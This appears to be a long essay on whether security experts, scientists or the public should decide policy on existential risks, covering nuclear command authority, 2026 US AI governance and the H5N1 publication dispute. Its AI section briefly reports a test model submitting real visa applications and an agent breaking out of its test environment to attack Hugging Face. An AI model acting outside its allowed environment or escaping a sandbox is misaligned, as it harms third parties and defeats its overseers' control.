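# Who should decide security policy on existential risks: security experts, scientists or the public

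## Who decides on extreme risks now

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extreme risks include existential risks and other risks of global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war that kills billions of people but leaves survivors who can rebuild. Few people make the decisions that raise or lower these risks. In countries with nuclear weapons, they are heads of government and the officials around them. In advanced AI, they are mostly the managers of a handful of companies, though American security officials are increasingly involved. Political theorists have long argued about whether a knowledgeable few should decide for everyone, and the question is harder to settle when a mistake could kill people in countries that had no part in the decision.

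### Is nuclear war an existential risk?

In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, James Scouras (2019) classes nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk because it could kill billions and set civilisation back by centuries. He thinks it is careless to call it existential, as people often do. He uses that term only for risks that threaten the species itself, and so everyone who would have lived later as well as everyone now alive. He finds no credible scenario in which nobody survives a nuclear war to repopulate the earth.

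Scouras reaches this conclusion by reviewing the ways people have thought nuclear weapons might cause extinction. In 1942 physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, worried that an atomic explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn through the whole atmosphere. They calculated that this was virtually impossible, and it hasn't happened in more than a thousand nuclear tests since. In the 1950s people feared that fallout would spread around the planet, as in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, until scientists understood that its range and duration are limited. In the 1970s the fear was loss of the ozone layer. The current concern is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere, cools the globe and ruins harvests. Scouras writes that few scientists seem to consider this an extinction threat,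 though he offers no survey as evidence. He also suspects that some disarmament campaigners talk about extinction because they expect it to persuade people.

Three mistaken fears are a good reason to distrust the next extinction story, but they do not show that it is mistaken too. If a war set civilisation back by centuries and people never recovered what they had lost, it would be existential on the broader definition but not on Scouras's, however many of them lived. If they recovered everything, it would not be existential on either. Survival alone therefore doesn't settle whether a war is existential, and Scouras says much more about survival than about recovery.

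Whether a risk is labelled existential matters less than one might expect when determining who should decide on it. A war that starves people on another continent imposes a risk on them without their agreement, whether or not humanity survives. Scouras also wants the analysis to include small nuclear wars, even those with few casualties, because each makes a larger war more likely.

### Informing, advising, consenting and deciding

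The security community consists of the officials, military officers, intelligence staff and cleared specialists who make and advise on security policy. (Scholars of international relations also use the phrase for a group of states that do not expect war with one another.) It includes scientists, such as physicists who design warheads in government laboratories. A physicist with the same training who criticises those warheads from a university may not belong to it. The two differ in who employs them and in their access to secrets.

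Arguments about giving outsiders a part in security policy often run together four things:

- **Being informed** means learning what a government or company plans to do, or has already done.
- **Advising** means giving a view that the decider is free to ignore.
- **Consenting** means holding a power of refusal: the decision cannot go ahead without this person's or body's agreement.
- **Deciding** means choosing among the options.

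A person can have a role in negotiating, approving or advising on a decision, or be briefed on it, without having the other roles. The US Senate must consent to a treaty before the president can ratify it, but the president's envoys negotiate the terms. A legislator can receive a secret briefing and have no power over anything in it. A government that runs a public consultation can honestly claim to have involved the public, even though the public has no power to stop it.

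### Nuclear weapons

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. No law requires Congress, the courts, the cabinet or the generals to agree. Officers check that the order really comes from the president, and the law obliges them to refuse an unlawful order, but they have no say in whether a lawful one is wise. Reformers have proposed requiring the agreement of a second person or of Congress, but so far they have not succeeded. Sterre van Buuren, in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, recalls Richard Nixon's 1974 boast that he could go into his office, pick up a telephone and have millions of people dead 25 minutes later.

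She describes the other nuclear states in much the same way, with one leader at the top and one or two officers at best as a check. (She writes of presidents, but in Britain, for example, the prime minister holds the authority.) In every nuclear state, a small group of military, scientific and bureaucratic experts in the executive branch controls day-to-day policy short of a launch. She describes parliaments, courts and citizens as sidelined.

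Although sidelined, legislators still have some say over nuclear weapons. Congress votes the money for American warheads, missiles and submarines, and the Senate can reject an arms control treaty. Their consent is needed for the size and cost of the arsenal, but not for a decision to use it, when there would be no time for a debate anyway.

Secrecy weakens even the power of consent that parliaments have. According to van Buuren, governments hide basic facts about the cost of nuclear weapons, the risk of accidents and how useful the weapons are. Only France and the United States publish how many warheads they own. Israel does not formally acknowledge having any, and India conceals the costs of even its nuclear energy programme. Every nuclear state is deliberately vague about when it would use its weapons. Archives that would show how past leaders made decisions take decades to open, if they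 open at all. In nuclear policy, the public therefore often lacks even the least demanding of the four roles, being informed.

Some of this secrecy is meant to aid deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. A threat may work better if the enemy does not know its limits. Van Buuren replies that the same secrecy covers up harm. She cites French nuclear testing in Polynesia, where it helped the state expose thousands of civilians to radiation. Her article is an opinion piece that favours disarmament, and defenders of present policy would reject much of her verdict, but they would not dispute that the president has sole authority or that governments keep a great deal hidden. Greater democracy at home would still exclude most of the people at risk. Van Buuren points out that if every American and every Russian voted on a war between their countries, only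 about 6% of humanity would have had a say.

### Advanced AI in the United States

Governments own nuclear weapons and decide how much to tell everyone else about them, but private companies own the most capable AI systems, and officials depend on those companies to find out what the systems have done.

As of October 2026, Congress had passed no law broadly regulating the development or use of AI, KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* reported, though California and some other states had enacted narrower measures, such as requirements to disclose when AI is in use. The first controls are therefore the developers' own policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These policies set out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and which safeguards it intends to have in place when a model reaches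 them. The company sets the thresholds, judges whether its own model has crossed them, and can change the policy later.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump, whose preferred name for AI in general is "super intelligence", called the deal morally binding. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*, a Czech news report, lists four commitments: internal controls that monitor what the models can do, internal teams to run those controls, cooperation with independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended, and the companies promised to work to keep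 their tools from hacking into or entering technical systems in unintended ways.

The White House announced dates for these commitments later, after officials met the signatories on 3 December. Each company would form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* also quotes a softer promise, that the companies "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by the January date to review compliance. Each company hires its own auditor, and the committee is part of its own board. The accord may well produce better information, but nothing in the reported terms lets an outsider stop a training run or a release, so those decisions stay with the companies.

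### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the government's own body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. Clayton is a corporate lawyer and former federal prosecutor who also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. The Financial Express article *Who is Jay Clayton* notes that he is not an AI researcher. He has called AI a national security issue and opposed a pause in its development, arguing that other countries would carry on.

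Three vice chairs serve under him: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as outside participants. The Force has 120 days to give Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the 120 days are counted from its first meeting, the report is due in mid-February 2027.

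The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It is also supposed to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This outreach includes ordinary people, but only by informing them or hearing their advice. The list does not include independent scientists. Science does have some channel through Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers.

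The Force formally adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It set up three committees, on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and a working group to implement the accord. Sacks took charge of a risk study. Any enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department, according to Clayton's comments in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. A few days later, Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) described the Force as concentrating on what it could do with existing law. The Justice Department has since announced its own task force, which will be its main point of contact with Clayton's group. It will also advise on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation", according to the founding memorandum, quoted in Bracewell's *The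 Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Most of the Force's work so far concerns how officials find out about accidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, unable to load a practice version of a government form, had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website in May and August. The department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. The day after the Force's first meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and handling incidents.

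Under its charter, the Force is only to examine whether the law should require companies to report breaches, so "must" overstated what it could demand. When it met again on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for incident reports, and members discussed how to encourage banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Recent incidents show why reporting is needed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment over the summer and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that AI firms then disclosed other breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. By mid-November the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump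 Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

Critics have attacked the Force's membership and its lack of legal power. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps infrastructure operators defend their networks, is not a member. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said this could hamper work with those operators. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress. That may change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

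For now the Force advises and Trump decides what the government does. In September he told a technology conference that fears of an AI takeover were "all a hoax". The companies still decide what to build. That same month Sacks, who supports a slowdown, told their leaders to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission for one, and he was roughly right that the decision was theirs.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The United Kingdom has no comparable law, and its AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with the companies that build them.

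### Three positions

There are three main answers to the question of who ought to decide:

- Security experts should decide alone, because they have the knowledge, the secrets and the speed that the task demands, a view close to what the political theorist Robert Dahl called guardianship.
- Scientists should share the decision, because officials cannot judge a danger well without people who understand it and are free to contradict them.
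- The public should share it too, because how much risk to run, and for what benefit, is a choice about other people's lives that no expertise can settle.

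## The case for leaving decisions to security experts

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, rejected expert control of nuclear weapons, but he set out the case for it more carefully than most of its supporters. He called the idea guardianship, meaning rule by a qualified minority on the ground that it knows best what serves everyone. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985) is a lecture he gave in Chile, then under military rule, based on his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, published the same year. In it he traces guardianship from Plato and Confucius to Lenin and grants that brutal governments have used it as an excuse. He doesn't think this refutes it, because the same test would also refute democratic ideals. He also thinks nuclear weapons are the strongest case for guardianship, since few policies are so complex and none could harm so many people.

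### The premises

Dahl's version of the argument has four premises:

- Good decisions about nuclear weapons require special knowledge.
- Most citizens lack this knowledge and have no realistic way to acquire it.
- A minority has it, or could learn it. The knowledge is partly instrumental (how the world works, and which means will achieve an end) and partly moral (which ends are worth pursuing).
- That minority will use its knowledge for the common good. Dahl calls this willingness virtue.

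People who defend present practice can add two more:

- Some decisions have to be made within minutes.
- Open debate would reveal information that an enemy could use.

These additions matter because they would keep the public out even if every citizen were wise and well informed.

The argument for relying on security experts requires only that they have enough knowledge and good will, by human standards, to decide better than everyone else would. Most people already reason this way about surgeons and airline pilots, and high stakes seem to strengthen it, since an ignorant decision about nuclear war could kill millions. In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko argues against Dahl that governing takes virtues and skills, that some people will always have more of them, and that it is therefore doubtful that everyone should have a vote at all.

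### The same argument about AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led AI programme in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would take charge of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and he thought it should. The leading researchers would move to a secure site and work under a government chain of command, perhaps with their companies as contractors. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he wrote. He thought the companies' security was far too weak to stop a foreign state from stealing their work.

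In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task. The commission wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with the leading companies, so those companies would still have done most of the work.

Both proposals rest heavily on the need for secrecy and speed. They are weaker on knowledge, because the people who understand advanced AI best work for the companies, and officials learn from them. A state programme would first have to recruit these people. Aschenbrenner also mainly compares government control with private control. He fairly points out that a president answers to voters, courts and Congress in ways that a chief executive does not, but this supports public authority over AI companies without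 giving a reason to confine that authority to security officials.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who take the security problem just as seriously, rejected the plan for an AI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that it would provoke rival states to sabotage it. Since security experts disagree, anyone who defers to them must still choose which ones to follow.

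### How much do the experts know?

A 2022 dispute over a handbook on nuclear deterrence raised the question of who is competent to judge security policy. The Louisiana Tech Research Institute had published the handbook for people in the defence world, and two physicists, Stewart Prager and Alan Kaptanoglu, had criticised it. Hudson Institute's *Is the United States Trying to Fight and Win Nuclear Wars* defends the handbook and describes its contributors as the country's top nuclear experts. The handbook's editor, Adam Lowther (2022), replied in *Guide to Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Great-Power Competition* that the physicists were dabbling in political science, history and strategy. He called them armchair generals, whereas his contributors included actual generals.

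Prager and Kaptanoglu (2022) answered that everyone is an armchair general on nuclear war, because nobody has fought one. (The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, but Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.) They accept that insiders know important technical facts about how the weapons operate, but deny that insiders know how a nuclear crisis would unfold. Apart from some game theory, they write, deterrence theory is "a collection of suspect assumptions and speculations" about how one state would react to another. They quote General Lee Butler, who once ran the US Strategic Air Command, making a similar point.

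Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, concedes in *Deterrence is Not Rocket Science* (2022) that deterrence theory is speculative and that in some respects everyone is an amateur. But he thinks some speculation is better informed. To deter a particular leader, a government needs to know what that leader wants, how much risk and pain he will accept, how he makes decisions, what he believes about the United States, and the state of his health. Historians, linguists and psychologists hold much of this knowledge. The defence establishment has some information that they lack, and can bring them together. Payne gives an example from 1945, when anthropologists, rather than the physicists who built the bomb, helped American leaders see that respect for the emperor's position would be key to getting Japan's armies to surrender.

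Payne is right that informed guesses are usually better than uninformed ones, but his own history of American policy makes the establishment's guesses harder to trust. In the 1960s the declared policy was Assured Destruction, which threatened an enemy's population and industry. Payne says officials assumed that any rational leader would fear what American leaders feared, and apparently didn't try to check how the Soviet leadership saw things. These officials had all the advantages of access he describes. He credits their successors with studying the Soviet leadership and, from the mid-1970s, correcting the mistake. Plans now aim to fit the threat to the opponent.

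Nobody can say with much confidence that the later theory deters better than the earlier one, because no nuclear war happened under either. Engineers could test a warhead to find out whether it worked, but strategists have almost no such feedback. Long experience without feedback can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

Dahl's examples also show experts failing at tasks much more ordinary than predicting a war. The United States put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did. By the time Dahl was writing, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to missiles with one warhead. As late as 1982, the command responsible for detecting an attack on North America had no reliable emergency power supply for its warning centre. Dahl thinks the planners would have benefited from ordinary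 people's respect for Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong probably will, though he doesn't claim that a random citizen could have designed the missile or the warning centre.

### Technical and moral knowledge

Dahl's main objection would still apply if the experts were better. He imagines a choice between two strategies. One offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, it will kill virtually everyone in the United States. The other is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Specialists might offer poor estimates of the probabilities, but they have no special authority on which gamble to take with other people's lives.

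Many real choices require moral judgment as well as technical knowledge. One is whether a country should fire back at enemy cities after its own have been destroyed, when deterrence has already failed. The American Catholic bishops said no in their 1983 pastoral letter on war and peace. An expert can help by estimating how many people a retaliatory strike would kill. In a 1962 German defence ministry war game, the players chose only military targets, yet their strikes would have killed an estimated 10 to 15 million people. But whether any purpose could justify those deaths is a moral question, and Dahl sees no reason to think that the small circle of nuclear decision-makers is especially good at answering moral questions.

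Dahl himself shows that security decisions can't be divided neatly, with experts supplying the facts and the public the values. Someone who thinks that all-out nuclear war is never justified must still estimate whether a small first strike would lead to one before deciding if the strike is permissible. A wrong estimate will produce a wrong moral verdict, however good the principle. The public needs experts to make such estimates. But an expert who presents only the final verdict has mixed his own values with the estimate, and citizens can't separate them unless he explains how he reached it.

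### The language of the specialists

Dahl suspected that specialising in nuclear weapons might dull a person's moral sense. Carol Cohn had already begun to observe how this could happen. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy in summer 1984 and the year she then spent at a university centre for defence technology and arms control. She sat in on lectures and arguments, and interviewed graduate students at different stages of their training.

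Cohn liked many of the analysts, whom she found humorous and decent, but their vocabulary appalled her. A "countervalue attack" meant burning cities, and "collateral damage" usually meant dead people. Analysts called the MX missile a "damage limitation weapon", though it was to carry ten warheads with a combined explosive power 250 to 400 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. They also talked about "surgically clean" strikes on an enemy's weapons and command centres. Cohn cites official estimates that such an attack would kill between 2 million and 50 million people.

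She also made the stronger claim that the language restricted what the specialists could discuss as well as how they sounded. When she asked questions in plain English, they treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. They took her seriously once she learned their terms, but she then found it hard to say what worried her. The terms described weapons and what weapons do to one another, and rarely referred to people. The nearest equivalent to "peace" was "strategic stability". After some months she noticed that her thinking was changing too.

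The University of California institute that hosted the 1987 conference where Cohn presented this work has since revisited it as one of its influential early papers (IGCC, 2025). But it is one observer's account of one centre, and without a comparison group Cohn could not show that analysts who used plainer words would have reached different conclusions. Surgeons also use detached language, and may operate better for it. Some practitioners do discuss moral questions, as in Roberts's collection *Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (2023), published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American warheads. Still, Cohn gives a good reason to include people in the discussion who haven't learned the analysts' language or who refuse to speak it.

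### Would the public judge any better?

A defender of expert rule can accept most of this and reply that ordinary people are no better at judging rare catastrophes. Stephen Breyer made a similar case in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), shortly before he joined the US Supreme Court. He thought public alarm pushed regulators to spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones, and he proposed that a small group of officials, insulated from politics, set priorities.

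An experiment that Dahl cites against experts counts equally against the public. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain rescue. When the researchers described the same options by how many would die, most chose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switched as readily as naive ones, which undermines the claim that experts have better judgement.

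Experts can judge risks with a long record, such as car accidents, much better than lay people by looking at the figures. Nuclear war and runaway AI have no such record. *The 'Better Argument' in Legitimate Risk Governance*, a study of disaster policy, accepts that distorted perceptions affect how the public evaluates risks, and recommends structured public deliberation as the remedy. It criticises plans to hand the decision to experts as impractical and hard to reconcile with political legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept decisions they disagree with.

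Choosing the experts is also difficult. The Hudson Institute's *(Mis)understanding Nukes* says that nuclear illiteracy spread after the Cold War "even among those who should know better", and gives William Perry, Secretary of Defense under President Clinton, as an example. If Perry doesn't qualify as a guardian, then having run the Pentagon is not a sufficient qualification, and somebody has to decide what is. Dahl concluded that nobody had found a satisfactory way to choose and train guardians, or to remove bad ones.

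### Motive and consent

Experts' knowledge is no protection if they put their own interests first, which can happen without corruption. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) examines US agencies that both run hazardous experiments and judge whether they are safe enough. In 2000, an Energy Department laboratory started a particle collider after one risk model put the chance of making a particle that might destroy the Earth at no more than 1 in 10,000. The laboratory's safety report called this a comfortable margin. The figure was an upper limit, not an estimate, and was later lowered to 1 in 100,000, but Johnson points out that federal regulators often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

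He thinks agencies are likely to judge such risks badly, partly because they want their own projects to go ahead, and suggests that ordinary judges with no technical background might do better. The same worry applies to people who have spent their careers on a weapon or an AI model. Even if they sincerely believe that it serves the common good, they may be the wrong people to make the final decision about it.

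In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the Harvard literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with government by consent, whoever controls them. A conventional war needs the cooperation of many people, including legislators who must authorise it and soldiers who must keep fighting it, and any of them can refuse. A nuclear war needs the cooperation of only a handful. Scarry argues that the US Constitution restrains war through Congress's power to declare it and through the Second Amendment, which she reads as spreading the authority to use arms across the whole population. She wants to abolish nuclear weapons because they bypass both restraints.

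Scarry's reading of the Second Amendment is unusual, but her argument doesn't need it. An objection that is harder to answer is that voters choose the president, and Congress pays for the weapons and has left the decision to use them with the president. Citizens have therefore consented to the arrangement, even if they will never consent to a particular launch. *Bomb Control*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also faults Scarry for comparing the executive to a monarch's court while ignoring the scientists and statesmen in and around the US government who have struggled for arms control since 1946.

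Dahl takes the point about elections seriously. He says American officials face political controls that work to some degree and may be sensitive to public opinion, while true guardians would face no such controls. He distinguishes delegating authority, which people can take back, from alienating it, which means giving it away for good. But Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy* quotes a warning from his book. If most people know too little even to set safe terms for delegating a decision, Dahl writes, they have in practice lost control of it, and elections merely "clothe a de facto regime of guardianship".

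President Eisenhower considered using nuclear weapons in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954 and again over Berlin in 1959, according to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014). He also gave certain military commanders the power to launch if they could not reach him. Americans had elected Eisenhower but not the commanders, and they could hardly have voted on the arrangement because they did not know about it. An election authorises experts to use only those powers that voters can find out about.

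### Which decisions are urgent?

If American sensors detected incoming missiles, the president would have about five to ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate before they landed, according to Prager and Kaptanoglu. This deadline exists partly by choice, because the United States keeps 400 land-based missiles in silos that an enemy could hit, and wants the option to launch them before that happens. It also has missiles on submarines, which an enemy would struggle to find and which could still be used days later. Prager and Kaptanoglu think the country could safely give up the option of launching on a warning. Supporters of the option reply that a president who gave it up might invite an attack on the silos. The public can debate both positions, and has plenty of time to do so.

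The need for extreme haste does little to support leaving decisions to experts. Dahl quotes an official who, from the Johnson administration to Carter's, was in charge of the "football", the case of launch documents that follows the president everywhere. He said that no new president he knew of had received more than a single memorandum about its contents, and that none could have opened the case. In a real emergency, an elected politician would choose, under terrible pressure, from options that specialists had written long before. Those specialists work slowly, and others could examine their work without delaying the response to an emergency.

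Governments take years over most decisions that raise or lower existential risk, such as designing a missile, choosing its targets or negotiating a treaty. Even in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers deliberated in secret for six days before he announced a blockade. That was too little time to hold a referendum, but enough to consult congressional leaders properly. Kennedy instead briefed them only just before his speech.

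A country can also settle some rules in advance. Van Buuren sees limits to this in the study *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*. Voters and legislators could not foresee every crisis, but they could still decide whether the president may use nuclear weapons first without anyone else's agreement. In most cases of first use, no missile would yet be in the air.

AI also involves both urgent and slower decisions. When an AI agent breaks into somebody else's computers, the staff who notice must be free to shut it down at once. But a company takes months to plan and train a new model, and then chooses its release date. Competitors may make the company feel rushed, but this pressure differs from that of an incoming missile because governments can reduce it by making rules for all the competitors at once.

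### Secrecy and the bird flu papers

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2011 paper, and two teams of virologists produced a difficult example the same year.

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a form that could travel through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health helped pay for the work. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Both wanted to show that H5N1 might be able to cause a human pandemic, and to help health agencies recognise dangerous changes in the wild.

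The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers before they were published. Most of the board's voting members were scientists and public health specialists from outside the government, and some had legal and security backgrounds. In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It feared that a malicious or careless person might use those details to start a pandemic. The journals were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the missing details to researchers and health officials who needed them.

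That condition proved hard to meet. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, mostly of flu researchers and health officials, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The group favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. H5N1 was circulating in many countries, so many laboratories had a claim to see the details, and nobody could devise a quick way to share them with only those laboratories.

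The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions clarified the danger, which was somewhat smaller than members had thought. Fouchier explained that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board now judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse. It also gave more weight to monitoring the virus in the wild and to the international cooperation this required. The government had also just issued a new policy for reviewing such research. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

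Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained to officials afterwards that they had designed the agenda to produce this result. Flu researchers had dominated the Geneva meeting too, and they had a professional interest in publishing.

The dispute supports part of the case for secrecy. The danger was serious enough for a board made up largely of scientists, whose profession prizes openness, to vote unanimously for censorship. It doesn't support leaving such decisions to security officials. What changed the board's mind included facts about the virus that Fouchier knew best, and a practical obstacle that health agencies understood better than anyone. A closed group of security specialists might have insisted on a restriction that would not have worked. (Fouchier had already described his findings at a conference in September 2011, before the board began its review.)

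The review also came very late, when the teams had already created the viruses and the only question left was who should read about them. Whether to do the experiments at all was a bigger decision, and the public could have debated it without any technical recipe. Everyone could understand that scientists proposed to make a deadly virus more contagious in order to learn how to prevent a pandemic. People did argue loudly about this, but only after the work was finished.

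### What a citizen needs to know

A person can judge a policy without knowing how to carry it out. To assess a plan for nuclear retaliation, citizens need to know what kinds of place the missiles would hit, roughly how many people would die, how often warning systems have failed, and how long the president would have to decide, but not the launch codes or the coordinates of a missile silo. Bruce Russett, a political scientist who advised the Catholic bishops on their letter, similarly thought the public had enough information to answer the key questions, as Paul Warnke reports in a review of *Controlling the Sword*, Russett's book on public opinion and national security.

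Dahl was less satisfied. Schaefer (1986), in a review of Dahl's *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, considers the public's lack of information the main problem Dahl raises. Dahl wanted new ways to inform and involve citizens, including citizen bodies.

Some useful facts are sensitive, including exactly what would lead a government to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House, the London policy institute, accepts that ambiguity about this can be useful, but warns that too much makes a misunderstanding between enemies more likely and excludes the public and most politicians. Governments can disclose more than they often suggest. Chatham House notes that Britain and the United States published intelligence about Russia's plans in Ukraine that they would once have kept secret.

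An official who wants to withhold information should be able to say what harm releasing it would do and why a summary would not be enough. But outsiders cannot check the official's answer without seeing the secret.

### Evaluators inside the companies

One remedy is to let a few independent people see the secret and report on it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to a similar arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay. Under it, embedded evaluators come from outside organisations but work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

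Letting outside evaluators examine an unreleased model, and the company's own tests of it, would deal with much of the objection from secrecy. They could do this without publishing anything that would help a thief or a terrorist, and they might catch mistakes that staff had missed or had reason to play down. Outsiders would no longer have to rely entirely on what a company chose to disclose after an accident.

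The value of this depends on the evaluator's terms. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss, or who needs its permission to publish, is closer to a consultant than an inspector. If he finds a serious danger and the company releases the model anyway, he has only advised on the decision. Requiring his agreement before any model is released would give him real power, but it would raise Dahl's question again. He may be able to say how often a model attacks other computers in tests, but he has no better claim than the company to decide how much of that risk everyone else should bear.

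During her year among the strategists, Cohn began to think as they did, even though she had arrived as a critic with no stake in their work. Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices and depend on its goodwill for access could easily begin to think like the company's staff. To reduce this danger, their home organisations could rotate them, pay them without the company's money, and publish their conclusions even if the company objected, leaving out only the hazardous details.

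## What nuclear war would do, and who measures it

A consequence assessment is a structured estimate of what an event would do and to whom, including how uncertain the estimate is. For a nuclear war, the main questions are how many people would die and where they live.

Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied the effects of nuclear war since the early 1980s, thinks deaths from blast, burns and immediate radiation are fairly easy to compute and could reach hundreds of millions. Famine and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many people, but those deaths are hard to predict, according to the abstract of his Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026).

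### From warheads to famine

In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University published one of the fullest estimates of who would starve, by joining a climate model to models of crops and fisheries. Their smallest war is a scenario that researchers have argued over since 2007. India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs over the other's cities, and each bomb is about as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, describes how earlier researchers got from the bombs to the soot. The Rutgers team continued from the soot to the famine. The whole calculation has seven steps:

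1. **Weapons and targets.** The researchers choose how many bombs explode, how powerful they are and what they hit. Here 100 bombs hit crowded cities and kill 27 million people directly.
2. **Fires.** The flash sets light to anything that burns, and the blast starts more fires, for instance by breaking gas lines. The researchers assume that each bomb burns 13 square kilometres, as the Hiroshima bomb did.
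3. **Soot.** They multiply the burned area by the fuel on each square metre, the share of it that burns, and the soot that each kilogram gives off, then subtract a fifth for what rain soon washes out. They had little data on South Asian cities, so they took fuel figures from rich countries and halved them. The result is 5 million tonnes of soot.
4. **Rise.** They place this soot 9 to 13.5 kilometres up, the height that simulations give for smoke from the wartime bombing of Hamburg and from a large Canadian wildfire. Sunlight then heats the soot and creates strong updrafts, a process that Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* calls self-lofting. In the stratosphere, above the weather, no rain can wash it out, and it stays for years.
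5. **Cooling.** Less sunlight reaches the ground. Average temperatures over farmland drop by as much as 1.5°C within two years and stay below normal for more than ten.
6. **Crop loss.** The world's main crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years. That may sound small, but it would be a bigger fall than any since United Nations records began in 1961.
7. **Trade and famine.** The team assumes that people eat all stored food in the first year and that countries stop exporting. Each country then gives as many of its people as it can 1,911 kilocalories a day, and the rest get nothing. By the end of the second year, 255 million people have no food.

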